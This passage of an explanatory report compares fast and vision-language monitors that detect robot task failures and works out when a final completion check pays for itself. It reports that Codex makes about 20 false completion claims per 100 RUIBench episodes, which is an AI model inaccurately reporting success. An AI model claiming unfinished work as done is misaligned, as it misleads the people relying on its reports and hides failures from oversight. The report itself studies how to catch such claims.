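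The slow monitor is a vision-language model that receives video of the attempt, the task description and the time remaining, and judges whether the robot is still making progress. It can detect when a robot is moving steadily but doing the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong spot, which the fast monitor often misses. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the fast monitor alone detected 44% of failures, and the two together detected 93%.

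Agia and colleagues tested two monitors on ten successful and ten failed attempts by a real robot to push a chair. The fast monitor caught eight failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm. But in a simulated box-closing task, the fast monitor wrongly stopped 6% of successful runs, the vision-language model 9%, and the pair 13%.

Zhou and colleagues have since built a fast monitor that also follows the objects. It tracks points on each object through the video, combines them with the positions of the arm and gripper, and estimates how likely that pattern would be in a successful demonstration of the task. An unlikely pattern raises an alarm within 100 milliseconds. The robot then returns its arm to the starting position and tries again. If that fails, the system calls a person or a language-model planner.

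They compared it with large models that used Sentinel's prompts, on simulated runs with deliberately introduced problems. The scores in the table measure how well each monitor ranks abnormal moments above normal ones. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Fast monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Object slips from the gripper | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robot heads for the wrong compartment | 0.49 | 0.97 |

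GPT-5 recognised slips almost as well as the fast monitor did, so for a slipping cup the main difference is the delay. The large gap in the last row may be partly due to training, because the fast monitor had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task and GPT-5 had not.

In a real test, the monitor detected when a ball fell back onto the table and when the drawer it was meant for closed. Zhou and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how many attempts the monitor saved. The fast monitor only checks whether the motion looks normal, so something still has to compare the result with the instruction to decide whether the task is complete.

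### When a check pays for itself

We can use Codex's rates in RUIBench to estimate when a final check is worthwhile. In 100 episodes, Codex makes about 92 completion claims, 20 false and 72 true. A judge that catches 81% of the false claims finds about 16 and misses 4. We assume it also rejects 10% of the true claims, or about 7.

Let *L* be the extra cost when a failure goes unnoticed, *f* the cost of a needless retry and *c* the cost of one check. The judge is worth using if

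16*L* > 7*f* + 92*c*.

Suppose a check takes 8 seconds and a needless retry takes 3 minutes, about as long as Codex takes to produce its typical 23 replies. The checks then take about 12 minutes per 100 episodes and the needless retries about 22. The judge saves as much time as it uses if an unnoticed failure wastes a little over 2 minutes.

The next table compares a failure that someone can fix in a minute, such as by putting the cup away, with one that ruins a product worth as much as 100 minutes of the robot's time.

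| Minutes lost per 100 episodes | Unnoticed failure costs 1 minute | Unnoticed failure ruins a product |
|---|---|---|
| Without a judge | 20 | 2,000 |
| With a judge: failures still unnoticed | 4 | 380 |
| With a judge: time for checks | 12 | 12 |
| With a judge: needless retries | 22 | 22 |
| With a judge: total | 38 | 414 |

The judge nearly doubles the time lost in the first case and prevents about four-fifths of the loss in the second. Fees would add at most about $7 per 100 episodes, which wouldn't change either conclusion.

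Whether the judge saves time on minor failures depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. The fresh judge in RUIBench rejected only 1.3% of Codex's true completions. At that rate, needless retries would take 3 minutes and the total would fall to 19 minutes, so the judge would roughly break even if each unnoticed failure wasted a minute. But the 1.3% comes from the 23 tasks whose outcomes were easiest to judge from the last images. The 11% false-alarm rate in *CycleVLA* is closer to the one assumed here, although GPT-5.2 was predicting failures before each step had ended. The 81% catch rate comes from the same 23 tasks as the 1.3%. If the judge caught only half of all false claims, each unnoticed failure would have to waste about 3.5 minutes for the judge to break even.

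The same judge is also harder to justify on a more reliable robot. If only 1 claim in 100 is false, the judge would catch it about four times in five, but it would also reject about 10 true completions. An unnoticed failure would have to waste about 53 minutes for the judge to break even. The owner of a very reliable robot may do better to check only the tasks where a mistake would be serious, or to respond to a rejection with a second look instead of a full retry.

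The product example also assumes that noticing the failure saves the product. If the robot has already dropped a glass, a correct verdict can't repair it, though it can stop the robot from reporting success. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a robot to the state it was in when an alarm went off, tries different responses, and compares how much more it takes to complete the task after each one. By that standard, an accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late for any response to help. A needless retry can also do harm, such as by reopening a sealed package. In the product example, the judge would reduce the total loss even if all 7 needless retries ruined a product, but only if the 16 failures it caught could still be repaired.
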